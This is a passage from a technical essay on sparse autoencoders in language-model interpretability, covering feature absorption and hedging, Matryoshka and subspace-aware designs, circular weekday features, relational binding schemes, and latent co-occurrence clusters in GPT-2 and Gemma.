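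These rates are probably underestimates, since the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

Later measurements suggest that the absorption rate depends heavily on the model. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. At layer 20, the rate was 11% in Gemma 2 2B and 15% in Llama-3-8B, but 0.7% in Qwen3-8B. It is unclear whether the Qwen SAE absorbs less in general or whether the spelling test detects less of its absorption.

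Absorption may also explain some failed interventions. *A is for Absorption* describes attempts to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. At layers 7 to 9 this often worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Switching off a latent that is already inactive would have no effect, although the paper does not check whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

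### Too many latents and too few

We don't know how many features a language model has, so an SAE will almost never have exactly the right number of latents. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, tested SAEs with too many and too few latents. In the test with too many, the toy data had four independent features, each present in 20% of inputs, and the SAE had eight latents. Four latents learned the individual features, one was a duplicate, two never fired, and one fired only when two particular features occurred together. Because the features were independent, that pair occurred in only 4% of inputs, so an SAE with spare latents can learn a combination even when the features are uncorrelated. The SAE also had room for a combination of the other two features, which would have lowered its L1 further, but it didn't learn one.

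The post then reports the same experiment with a tied SAE, whose encoder weights are the same as its decoder directions. In the more common untied SAE, the two can differ. The tied SAE learned one latent for each of the four features and left its other four latents unused. It still recovered every feature when one feature was the parent of two others.

Tying the weights works because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The "animal" latent has to read $a-d$ but write $a$. Suppose a tied SAE had one latent along $a$ and another along $(a+d)/\sqrt2$. A dog would activate both, with strengths of 1 and 1.41, and the reconstruction would be $2a+d$ instead of $a+d$. The SAE can only avoid this double counting by keeping its directions at right angles.

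However, tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had problems that resembled absorption. The post attributed these to the SAEs having fewer latents than the model had features. It tested this explanation on 20 features of different strengths and frequencies, using SAEs with five latents. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs cleanly represented the five features that would have caused the most reconstruction error if left out.

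That changed when feature 12, which had no latent of its own, was always active whenever feature 5 or 7, two of the five, was active. The tied SAE's latents for 5 and 7 each included some of feature 12 and a small negative amount of the other feature. The negative amounts compensate when both latents fire and would otherwise add too much of feature 12. They also keep the two latents at right angles, so a penalty on similar directions would not affect them.

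A mixed latent fires strongly on its main feature and weakly when it picks up only the other one, so its activation strengths form several peaks. On the post's toy data, penalising the weak firings restored clean latents. In a harder case, where the parent was the feature with the most expected error, the same penalty left the parent with no latent. It also hasn't worked well on language models, probably because the peaks overlap.

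### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this mixing in more detail. The paper calls it hedging when an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features and one latent mixes parts of both.

A single latent is enough to show why. Suppose again that 20% of inputs contain other animals and 5% contain dogs, and that the latent has the same encoder and decoder weights. If it points along $a$, it reconstructs cats exactly but misses $d$ on every dog, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it tilts towards $d$ by an angle $\theta$, the average error is

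$$0.20\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

For a small tilt, the added error on cats grows with $\theta^2$, while the error on dogs shrinks in proportion to $\theta$, so some tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the tilt is about 13 degrees and the latent contains 0.24 times as much "dog" as "animal". Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, and it learned a ratio of about a quarter. In a similar experiment in *Broken Latents*, with two child features and one unrelated feature, the latent merged the parent with both children and left out the unrelated feature.

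The sparsity term in the SAE's loss causes absorption, while the reconstruction term causes hedging. Absorption requires "animal" and "dog" to have their own latents, and it leaves a negative component of "dog" in the "animal" latent's encoder. In hedging, "dog" has no latent of its own, and a positive component of it is mixed into both the encoder and the decoder of the "animal" latent. Widening the SAE tends to reduce hedging but increase absorption.

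A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't stop hedging on nested features. Dogs always activate the "animal" latent, so adding some "dog" to it doesn't make it fire more often. The penalty can help if the features are correlated but the second sometimes occurs alone, since the mixed latent would then fire on extra inputs. In one such case, Chanin and colleagues found hedging with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but none with 0.1. Negatively correlated features also cause hedging, but the latent then includes a negative amount of the second feature. The penalty made no difference in that case either. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the positively and negatively correlated cases.

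A language model's true features are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's. They subtracted the movement expected by chance and compared the result with that of an SAE trained equally long without new latents.

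On Gemma 2 2B, they found the most hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. In one example, an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages mainly use to link stylesheets, lost a component when a new latent for stylesheet code was added. The measure can't distinguish hedging from plain combinations. If an SAE had a "red square" latent and then gained one for "red", the old latent might also shift, and the measure would count that as hedging.

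### What the remedies fix

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) tests a version whose loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first $m$ latents for several values of $m$. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary then has to reconstruct dogs without the "dog" latent. If "animal" is inactive on dogs, the smallest dictionary's error is 2 rather than 1. With $\lambda=0.2$ at both levels, keeping "animal" inactive would reduce the sparsity penalty by only about 0.3, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss. On toy data with a tree of nested features, a standard SAE absorbed the parent features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly the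 right directions.

But a small inner dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. The "animal" latent stays on for dogs, but the loss favors mixing some of "dog" into it. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child feature in the parent latent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. However, they had started that SAE at the correct solution, so the experiment shows that training stays near that solution but not that training would find it. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

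On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This balanced SAE beat both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. Heavier inner weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next, and balancing the weights doesn't address this problem.

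Another approach to absorption is to penalize similar directions. In the absorbed pair, the "animal" and "dog" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, whereas the separate features are at right angles. OrtSAE uses one such penalty, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses another, which adds the squared dot products between directions across the whole dictionary to the loss. Neither penalty would fix the hedged latents in the 20-feature experiment, because those latents were already at right angles.

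Jin and colleagues argue that the problem arises because L1 and TopK treat each input separately. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, pairs each latent with its most similar neighbour and measures the activity of each across a whole batch as the square root of the sum of its squared strengths. In a batch with 20 cats and 5 dogs, the total L1 is 30 for separate latents and 27.1 for the absorbed pair, so L1 favours absorption. The new measure gives $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt5\approx7.24$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}\approx7.63$ for the absorbed pair, so it favours separate latents.

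The reversal is only partial, because the measure in this example is lowest, at about 7.07, when the "dog" latent has absorbed a third of the "animal" direction. Jin and colleagues derive the point beyond which the measure discourages absorption, and 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked were past it. They also multiply the measure by the squared similarity of the two directions, which makes the full penalty zero for features at right angles. This removes the remaining incentive for partial absorption in the example and prevents unrelated latents from merging. Without this factor, the absorption rate was slightly lower, but the reconstructions were much worse.

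Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents, of which an average of 100 were active. In the table, a fidelity of 1 means replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means the reconstruction does no better than deleting the activation. Dead latents are ones that never fire.

| Method | Absorption rate | Similarity to nearest latent | Fidelity | Dead latents |
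|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| Cross-sample consistency | 6.6% | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

All three remedies cut absorption by more than half with little loss of fidelity. Matryoshka reduced it most. It had the lowest fidelity of the four, but at layer 20 it tied for the highest, so the loss may depend on the layer. The difference in absorption between OrtSAE and the consistency method is within the margin of error over five training runs. The consistency method did better on the two 8-billion-parameter models, with 4.1% against 9.8% on Llama and 0.2% against 0.3% on Qwen. Jin and colleagues caution that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

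None of these figures measures hedging. A hedged "animal" latent fires on every dog, and more strongly than on cats, so it would pass the absorption test. Matryoshka could therefore have a low absorption rate even if its inner latents mix parent and child features, as Chanin and colleagues expect.

### Parts with exceptions

The latent that fired only when two independent features occurred together is a plain combination, like "red square". The absorbing "dog" latent is a combination only in its decoder, which adds "animal" and "dog". It fires on the same inputs as a pure "dog" latent would, so a researcher who looked only at when it fires would see nothing wrong.

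Hedged latents fall between parts and combinations, and are closer to combinations when the features occur together more often. If dogs made up three quarters of all animals instead of a fifth, the calculation above would give a latent with 0.85 times as much "dog" as "animal", which is close to a plain combination.

The absorbed "animal" latent is a third kind of object, a part with exceptions. Its direction is correct, and an animal is present whenever it fires, but it doesn't fire for every animal. Relabeling it "animals other than dogs" would describe when it fires, but there is little reason to think that the model uses such a feature. For "short", there is evidence that later layers use the general property that the main latent missed.

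This partly supports the January 2025 comment, which named hierarchies as a case where SAEs might do more than find composed features. But unlike in the comment's proposal, the group of latents here represents a part rather than a combination, because a researcher has to read the "animal" latent together with the latent for every exception to tell whether an animal is present. In the spelling study, the researchers could find the exceptions because they knew the first letter of every token. Nobody has a complete list of cases to check against for a property such as deception.

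## What if the model's encoding is not a sum of separate directions?

So far, every activation has been a sum of feature directions, just like an SAE's reconstruction. A correct dictionary therefore always existed, even when training didn't find it. But a model could instead spread one feature over several dimensions, change a feature's direction according to its role in a sentence, or carry information in the ratio between two strengths. An SAE may still reconstruct such activations accurately, but its latents become harder to interpret.

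### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, each one is about 51 degrees from the last, so adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees, and the day after Sunday is Monday again. They asked models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. Intervening on the circles in Mistral and Llama showed that both models use them to answer.

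A circle takes two numbers to describe, as the coloured shapes did, but colour and shape varied independently, so each number was a feature in its own right. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because, wherever the axes are, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. "Monday" is not a combination in the way that "red square" is, because neither of its two coordinates means anything alone.

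An SAE could represent the circle with four latents, two along each axis in opposite directions. At most two would be active at once. But more latents, spaced evenly around the circle, can reconstruct the same points with a lower L1, because every point is then closer to some latent's direction. If all points on a circle of radius 1 are equally common, the average L1 for exact reconstruction with $n$ latents is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$:

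| Latents around the circle | Average L1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

This is called tiling because each latent covers a short stretch of the curve. For the days of the week, seven latents are enough to bring both L0 and L1 down to 1. Each would look interpretable, with one for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on. A researcher who read them one at a time would learn which day was present but not that the model had arranged the days in a circle.

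Engels and colleagues found the circles by clustering latents that had similar directions or fired on the same tokens, reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time, and looking at the shape of the result. This revealed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

### How real SAEs cover a curve

An SAE can represent a curve without tiling it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. They contrast this with shattering, where different latents cover different stretches of the curve, and dilution, where many overlapping latents are active at each point and no small group is enough.

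Researchers built synthetic activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. Lower limits shattered the shapes, and higher limits diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct curves such as weekdays, colours and years. Accuracy kept improving as the number of latents rose well past the number of dimensions each curve occupies, so these SAEs were in the diluted regime. The curves affect the model's output, since moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly.

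The latents for years are particularly relevant to the January 2025 comment. Most of the SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for "ends in 7" and one for "1980s" together pick out 1987. In an idealised case, ten digit latents and ten decade latents would cover a century, which would otherwise need 100 latents, one for each year. So a group of latents can act compositionally even on a feature that looks like a single curve. It is unclear whether the model also uses the digit and the decade separately, because these results describe when latents fire, not what later layers do with them.

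Finding the latents that belong to one curve is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues tested several measures on three concepts whose important latents they already knew. Similarity between directions did not group these latents correctly, but measures of which latents are active together worked better. One of these measures fits a statistical model that separates direct links between latents from links that other latents explain. Two latents in the same small fixed group get a positive link, while two that cover different stretches of a curve get a negative one because they are rarely active together. The method recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

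### Why the L1 penalty prefers to split

Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal sparse decoder would capture a curve if the dictionary contained a suitable small group of latents that were not too similar to one another. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, June 2026) helps explain why trained SAEs don't end up with such a dictionary. It proves that adding latents between existing ones lowers the L1 objective.

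The point halfway between two axes on the circle, $(0.71, 0.71)$, shows how the proof works, with $\lambda=0.2$ as before. With one latent along each axis, shrinkage lowers both strengths by 0.1, to 0.61. The error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.24, for a loss of about 0.26. A new latent in the direction of the point would have a strength of 0.9, an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19. The error left by the two axis latents points in exactly the new latent's direction, so the new latent can always reduce it. In $d$ dimensions, this error is $\sqrt d$ times as long as the one a single well-aligned latent would leave.

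Dalili and Mahdavi showed that an SAE with a spare latent can rotate it towards such a point without the loss ever rising, and that the loss falls once the latent is close enough to become active. The correct set of axes is therefore not a minimum of the objective. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The feature's values are spread evenly over a circle, a sphere or a higher-dimensional equivalent with radius $t$.
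- $\lambda$ is small compared with $t$.
- The SAE has more latents than the feature has dimensions.
- Each input gets the best possible strengths, whether or not an encoder could compute them.

They also worked out how many latents splitting can require. Suppose an SAE may use at most $k$ latents for the feature on any input, with $k<d$, and has to reconstruct every value to within $\varepsilon$. The number of latents it needs is at least

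$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent, covering a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 32 latents, and covering it to within 0.05 takes 63. Halving the error roughly doubles the number for a circle, and the same formula gives a factor of 16 for a five-dimensional feature. If $k$ is at least $d$, the exponential growth disappears.

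From this, Dalili and Mahdavi argue that training pushes an SAE towards one active latent per feature and a number of latents that grows like $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$. This step is less rigorous than the theorems. In the table above, going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the average L1 by 0.22, but going from 16 to 32 lowers it by only 0.01. The theorems cover one feature at a time, but a real SAE has to divide its latents among many features, and for many of these an extra latent would lower the loss more than a seventeenth latent on a circle would. I therefore expect L1 to cause splitting, but often much less than the formula suggests.

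### Groups of latents as the basic unit

Dalili and Mahdavi's solution is to make the basic unit a group of latents. Their design, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), gives group $k$ its own encoder $E_k$ and decoder $D_k$. For each activation it computes $E_kx$ for every group, keeps the few groups where this vector is longest, and sets the rest to zero. Leaving out an extra term that keeps rarely used groups active, the loss is

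$$\mathcal L(x)=\Big\lVert x-\sum_{k\in T(x)}D_kE_kx\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda_{\dim}\sum_k\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_* ,$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of groups kept. The last term, the nuclear norm, discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. There is no penalty on the individual strengths inside a group, so a point halfway between two axes costs no more than a point on one of them. They proved that when only one group may be active, the group is large enough and $\lambda_{\dim}$ is below $t^2/d$, the lowest loss always puts the whole feature in one group.

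The comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data and amount of training for each design. The table leaves out one design, which had an absorption rate of 0.240.

| Design | Automated interpretability score | Mean absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.710 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| JumpReLU | 0.698 | 0.553 | 1.000 |
| TopK | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| BatchTopK | 0.840 | 0.192 | 0.993 |
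| SASA | 0.833 | 0.046 | 0.989 |

SASA cut absorption by more than half compared with TopK, the next best design, with slightly worse reconstruction. In a separate comparison with existing SAEs, SASA used half as much training data and reduced absorption from 37.2% to 6.6% on GPT-2, but only from 24.0% to 18.3% on Mistral 7B. On Mistral, SASA also explained more variance (98.6% against 96.7%) with 80 active latents instead of 285.

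Absorption tests the theory only indirectly, though, because it arises between two nested features that can each have a single direction, whereas the theorems are about one feature with several dimensions. The clearest evidence on splitting is an example. Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years in GPT-2 contained 35 latents in total, while a single SASA group with six directions responded to all three and to seasons.

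This could be an improvement or a new kind of merging. If the model has separate circles for days and months, as the clusters suggest, then a group that covers both has combined two features. Six directions also can't capture all the variance, since Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 dimensions to account for 90% of it in activations on their time-related prompts. Finding the right group also doesn't explain how the model arranges values inside it, which they still had to work out largely by hand.

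### Who bites whom

A different problem arises when the same parts can combine in more than one way. If a model represented "dog bites man" by adding a direction for "dog" to a direction for "man", it would represent "man bites dog" identically. To distinguish the two sentences, it has to bind each noun to a role. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys several ways to do this.

In additive matrix binding, the model multiplies each part's vector by a matrix for its role, then adds the results. The code for a biter $x$ and a victim $y$ is $Ax+By$. Let "dog" be $(1,0,0,0)$ and "man" be $(0,1,0,0)$. Suppose $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ swaps its first two numbers with its last two. The victim "man" then becomes $(0,0,0,1)$.

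Another option is the outer product $xy^T$, a simple form of tensor product, which multiplies every number in $x$ by every number in $y$. With "dog" as $(1,0)$ and "man" as $(0,1)$, "dog bites man" becomes a two-by-two matrix with a single 1 in the top right corner. Multiplying this matrix by the vector for "man" returns the vector for "dog", so the model can recover who bit the man. The table below lists the matrix's rows one after the other.

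| Scheme | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Matrix binding | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Outer product | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

Matrix binding still produces a sum of directions, so an SAE can in principle find them all. But it would find two latents for "dog", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call this feature multiplicity and the duplicates echo features. With random matrices, the two directions would be nearly at right angles, so the angle between them would not suggest that they represent the same concept. A researcher could detect echoes by finding one matrix that maps many latents onto their partners.

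Echoes could also make it harder to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to the current token. A probe for toxic text, trained on a harmless word that follows a toxic one, would learn the direction of the copy. The probe might predict toxicity well, but removing that direction could have little effect if later layers mostly use the original feature.

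The survey does not discuss how sparsity complicates this. A sentence like "dog bites man" has one biter and one victim, so, as in the red-square case, an SAE with enough latents would lower its loss by learning the whole sentence as a unit.

With an outer product, that unit would be correct. The directions for "dog bites man" and "dog bites cat" are at right angles, so they share no component for "dog". For 100 nouns, matrix binding needs 200 directions and an outer product needs 10,000. Many of those pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such missed features dark matter. In this idealised setting, one could tell which scheme the model used from the latents' directions. If the nouns' directions are at right angles, two whole-sentence latents that share a biter would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 under matrix binding and 0 under an outer product. A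 real model would have to fit the outer product into fewer dimensions, which would make the difference less clear.

The survey found only mixed evidence that networks use outer products. It also describes schemes that might leave an SAE with nothing meaningful to find. For example, a model could mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them similar identifier vectors. If the identifiers are arbitrary and change from one text to the next, no fixed direction corresponds to any of them.

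### A binding code that researchers could check

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tests these predictions on a small transformer with a known task. Each prompt contained facts like "Alice lives in Paris", and the model had to retrieve the answer given an entity and a relation. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, the first layer separately wrote each fact's answer and an address identifying its entity and relation. The second layer found the address that matched the question.

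The address was almost exactly a sum of an entity vector, a relation vector and a constant, which together explained 99.8% of the variance between addresses. The model also depended on the address, since it switched to a wrong fact's answer when the researchers copied the matching address onto that fact and corrupted the original.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. They scored the SAEs by the F1 of the best latent for each item, which is 1 if the latent fires on every instance of the item and nothing else. After the first layer, the average F1 was 0.958 for answers but only 0.195 for whole addresses, even though a linear probe could identify the addresses perfectly.

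If the model builds addresses from parts, a correct dictionary should have latents for entities and relations and none for whole addresses. It should therefore score low on addresses, although the paper presents the missing address latents as a limitation of SAEs. If the 1,000 addresses came from 100 entities and 10 equally common relations, only a tenth of a perfect entity latent's activations would be on a given address containing that entity, for an F1 of 0.18.

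The scores for the parts are more worrying, because a dictionary that had found the model's parts would score close to 1. Where the address was still separate from the answer, the SAE scored 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. This may be because eight latents were active on average, far more than two parts need, which leaves room for latents that cover only some cases. The SAE explained about 99.9% of the variance but found neither the combinations nor clean parts.

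### Order in the strengths

Models can also encode order without changing any directions. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes a small attention-only transformer that represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum whose relative weights encode the order. Suppose the first item gets a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. If "dog" is $(1,0)$ and "man" is $(0,1)$, then "dog, man" is $(0.7,0.3)$ and "man, dog" is $(0.3,0.7)$. An SAE with one latent for each noun reconstructs both pairs exactly, with the same two latents active each time and only their strengths differing.

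*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) tests what SAEs learn from this model, whose task is to copy two items in order. In one SAE, the strength of one latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the graded latent made the model swap its two outputs in 49.8% of all cases and in 77.8% of cases where the latent was active.

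Those two percentages imply that the latent was active for about 64% of outputs, so one could infer little about the order from knowing only that it was active. An analysis that records only which latents fire, such as Bhalla and colleagues' method for grouping latents, would treat strong and weak firings of the graded latent as the same. The intervention is good evidence that the strength affects the output, but both studies used a toy task, and language models may not encode order this way.

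### Each design assumes a geometry

These are all examples of a more general problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses it through the set of inputs that can activate a latent. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can represent a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction at distances of 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 1.5 is active for the concepts at both 2 and 3, and no threshold isolates the one at 2. TopK instead compares latents with one another, which separates concepts by angle, but it also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

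Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters that each stood for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that needed a different boundary. In a second test, the five clusters each had a different dimension, ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

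They also built SpaDE, a design that gives each latent a reference point and activates the latents whose points are closest to the input. The activation strengths always add up to 1, but the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the most specific latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten types of image in the vision model DINOv2.

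All of these tests used concepts that exclude one another. A word in the grammar, for example, is either a noun or a verb. One latent per cluster is right for such concepts. But coloured shapes also form four separate clusters, and SpaDE would naturally put one reference point on each, giving a latent for "red square" rather than separate latents for "red" and "square". A design that scores well on exclusive concepts could therefore do worse on concepts that combine. A researcher would need to know how the model arranges its concepts before choosing the right design, and that is much of what they hoped to learn from the SAE.

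## Can a group of latents encode a combination that no single latent shows?

Researchers can investigate how a model arranges its concepts, without assuming an arrangement in advance, by looking at which latents fire together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this in the December 2024 study behind the January 2025 comment. They found that most latents fire independently, but a small fraction form clusters. In a few clusters, the latents seem to mean more together than separately.

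### From shared tokens to clusters

Clarke and colleagues used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, they studied layers 0 and 8, with seven dictionary sizes at layer 8 ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, they used Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21. They recorded which latents were active on each token of a large text sample, then counted the tokens on which each pair of latents was active together. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.

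Raw counts are misleading because a few latents fire on a large share of all tokens and therefore co-occur with almost everything. Clarke and colleagues corrected for this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|}.$$

Suppose latent A fires on 1,000 tokens, latent B fires on 800, and they share 600. Their similarity is $600/1{,}200=0.5$. If latent C fires on 100,000 tokens, including all 1,000 of A's, then A and C share more tokens than A and B do, but their similarity is only 0.01.

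Clarke and colleagues then drew a graph with a link between every pair of latents that ever fired together. The graph had a very large number of weak links, so they searched for a cut-off that would leave at most 200 latents in the largest connected group, and removed every link below it. Many latents then had no links, and the rest formed clusters. In Gemma, they also had to ignore special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, because so many latents fired together on those tokens that the cut-off became very high.

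Finally, they collected tokens that activated a given cluster, reconstructed each token's activation using only that cluster's latents, and plotted the results along their principal components (PCA). The plots therefore show what the cluster contributes to the reconstruction and leave out everything else in the activation.

Jaccard similarity works best for latents that are about equally common. If dogs make up a fifth of all animals, "dog" and "animal" latents have a similarity of 0.2, even if "dog" never fires without "animal". *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several alternatives, including the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of times both latents fire together by the count of the rarer one. It would give this pair a score of 1. If the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", the two never fire together and both measures are zero.

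The method could also miss parts that combine freely. Suppose 1% of tokens describe coloured shapes, with ten equally common colours and ten equally common shapes. "Red" and "square" latents would fire together 100 times as often as chance predicts, but their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.05, because each usually fires with some other shape or colour. The cut-off might remove this link, even though the red-square debate is about this kind of composition.

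### An amount between "some" and "all"

The clearest example in Gemma is a cluster at layer 12, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents. It fires on the word "of" in phrases that describe an amount. These are its main latents:

| Latent | Phrase it responds to when read alone |
|---|---|
| 12257 | "one of", as in "one of our most popular packages" |
| 5004 | "one of" a stated number, as in "one of five members" |
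| 15441 | "some of" |
| 12649 | "all of" |

Latent 12257 is active in every case, and the other three latents in the cluster act as modifiers. When the latents for "some of" and "all of" are both active, the phrase is usually something like "most of". It tends to describe a smaller amount, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent is stronger, and to be closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger.

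"Most of" lies between "some of" and "all of", whereas a red square is both red and square. The two latents act more like markers at either end of a scale, which the model could represent as a single feature with many values. Another combination in the cluster is closer to the red square. The latents for "one of" a stated number and for "all of" fire together on phrases such as "each of the four datasets", which mention a number and also cover every item.

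The labels for these phrases are approximate. Clarke and colleagues assigned them by searching the text, and counted a phrase as "one of" a stated number if a number word, or a word such as "these" or "any", appeared anywhere in the surrounding text. They acknowledged that the distinction between the two kinds of "one of" was the least clear.

Clarke and colleagues describe the mixtures as predictable from what each latent means alone. This cluster is therefore only modest evidence for the strong reading of the January comment, that a group of latents encodes more than its members do individually.

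### A weekday and a missing space

The weekday cluster provides better evidence. It comes from a 24,576-latent SAE at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. Seven of its eight latents fire on one day each. In the PCA plot, the days form a ring in the correct order, similar to the circle Engels and colleagues had found.

Unlike Engels and colleagues, Clarke and colleagues saw several nested rings. GPT-2 has one token for "Monday" with a leading space, the usual form mid-sentence, and another without it. Only the Monday latent fires on the token with the space, but on the token without it, the cluster's eighth latent, number 8838, also fires about as strongly. Latent 8838 does the same for the other days, so the day latent identifies the day and latent 8838 indicates that the space is missing.

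On its own, the hub would seem to be a second latent for Tuesday, because the texts that activate it most strongly are mainly about Tuesdays. Clarke and colleagues only saw its role when they looked at it together with the day latents. This may be partly because researchers often label a latent from its strongest activations. Someone who also sampled the hub's weaker activations would presumably have found "Monday" and "Friday" without spaces, and could have worked out its role without looking at the cluster.

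The same problem came up with words such as "first" and "second" at layer 21 of Gemma. Three latents seemed to respond to "first" when judged by their strongest examples. Across the whole cluster, one fired most on "first", but the other two fired about equally on every word in the series.

Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for months and years in GPT-2. Other hubs at layer 0 distinguished "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans". The weekday cluster is therefore one of several, though most of these examples concern the spelling of single tokens.

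The hubs also show that the dictionary is only partly factored. A fully factored dictionary could use a single latent for a missing space on any word, but this SAE has one hub for days and another for months. Each hub therefore represents a combination, such as "a day of the week, without a space".

### Position in a short URL

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 24,576 latents has a cluster of five latents that fires mostly on the random-looking strings at the end of social media links. Most of the tokens in these strings are one or two characters long. Different latents are active in different parts of the string, except for latent 19054, which fires mainly on lower-case characters. In a PCA plot, single-character tokens are arranged by their distance from the start of the string.

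Clarke and colleagues suggested that the latents together might identify a token's position, but they did not measure how accurately. If each of the other four latents is active over one continuous stretch, their on-off patterns alone cannot distinguish every position. Four overlapping stretches divide a string into at most seven sections in which at least one latent is active, and the plots cover eleven positions. Positions that share a pattern would have to be distinguished by how strongly the latents activate. Clarke and colleagues proposed training classifiers to recover the position from the latents and from the model's own activations, then comparing their accuracy.

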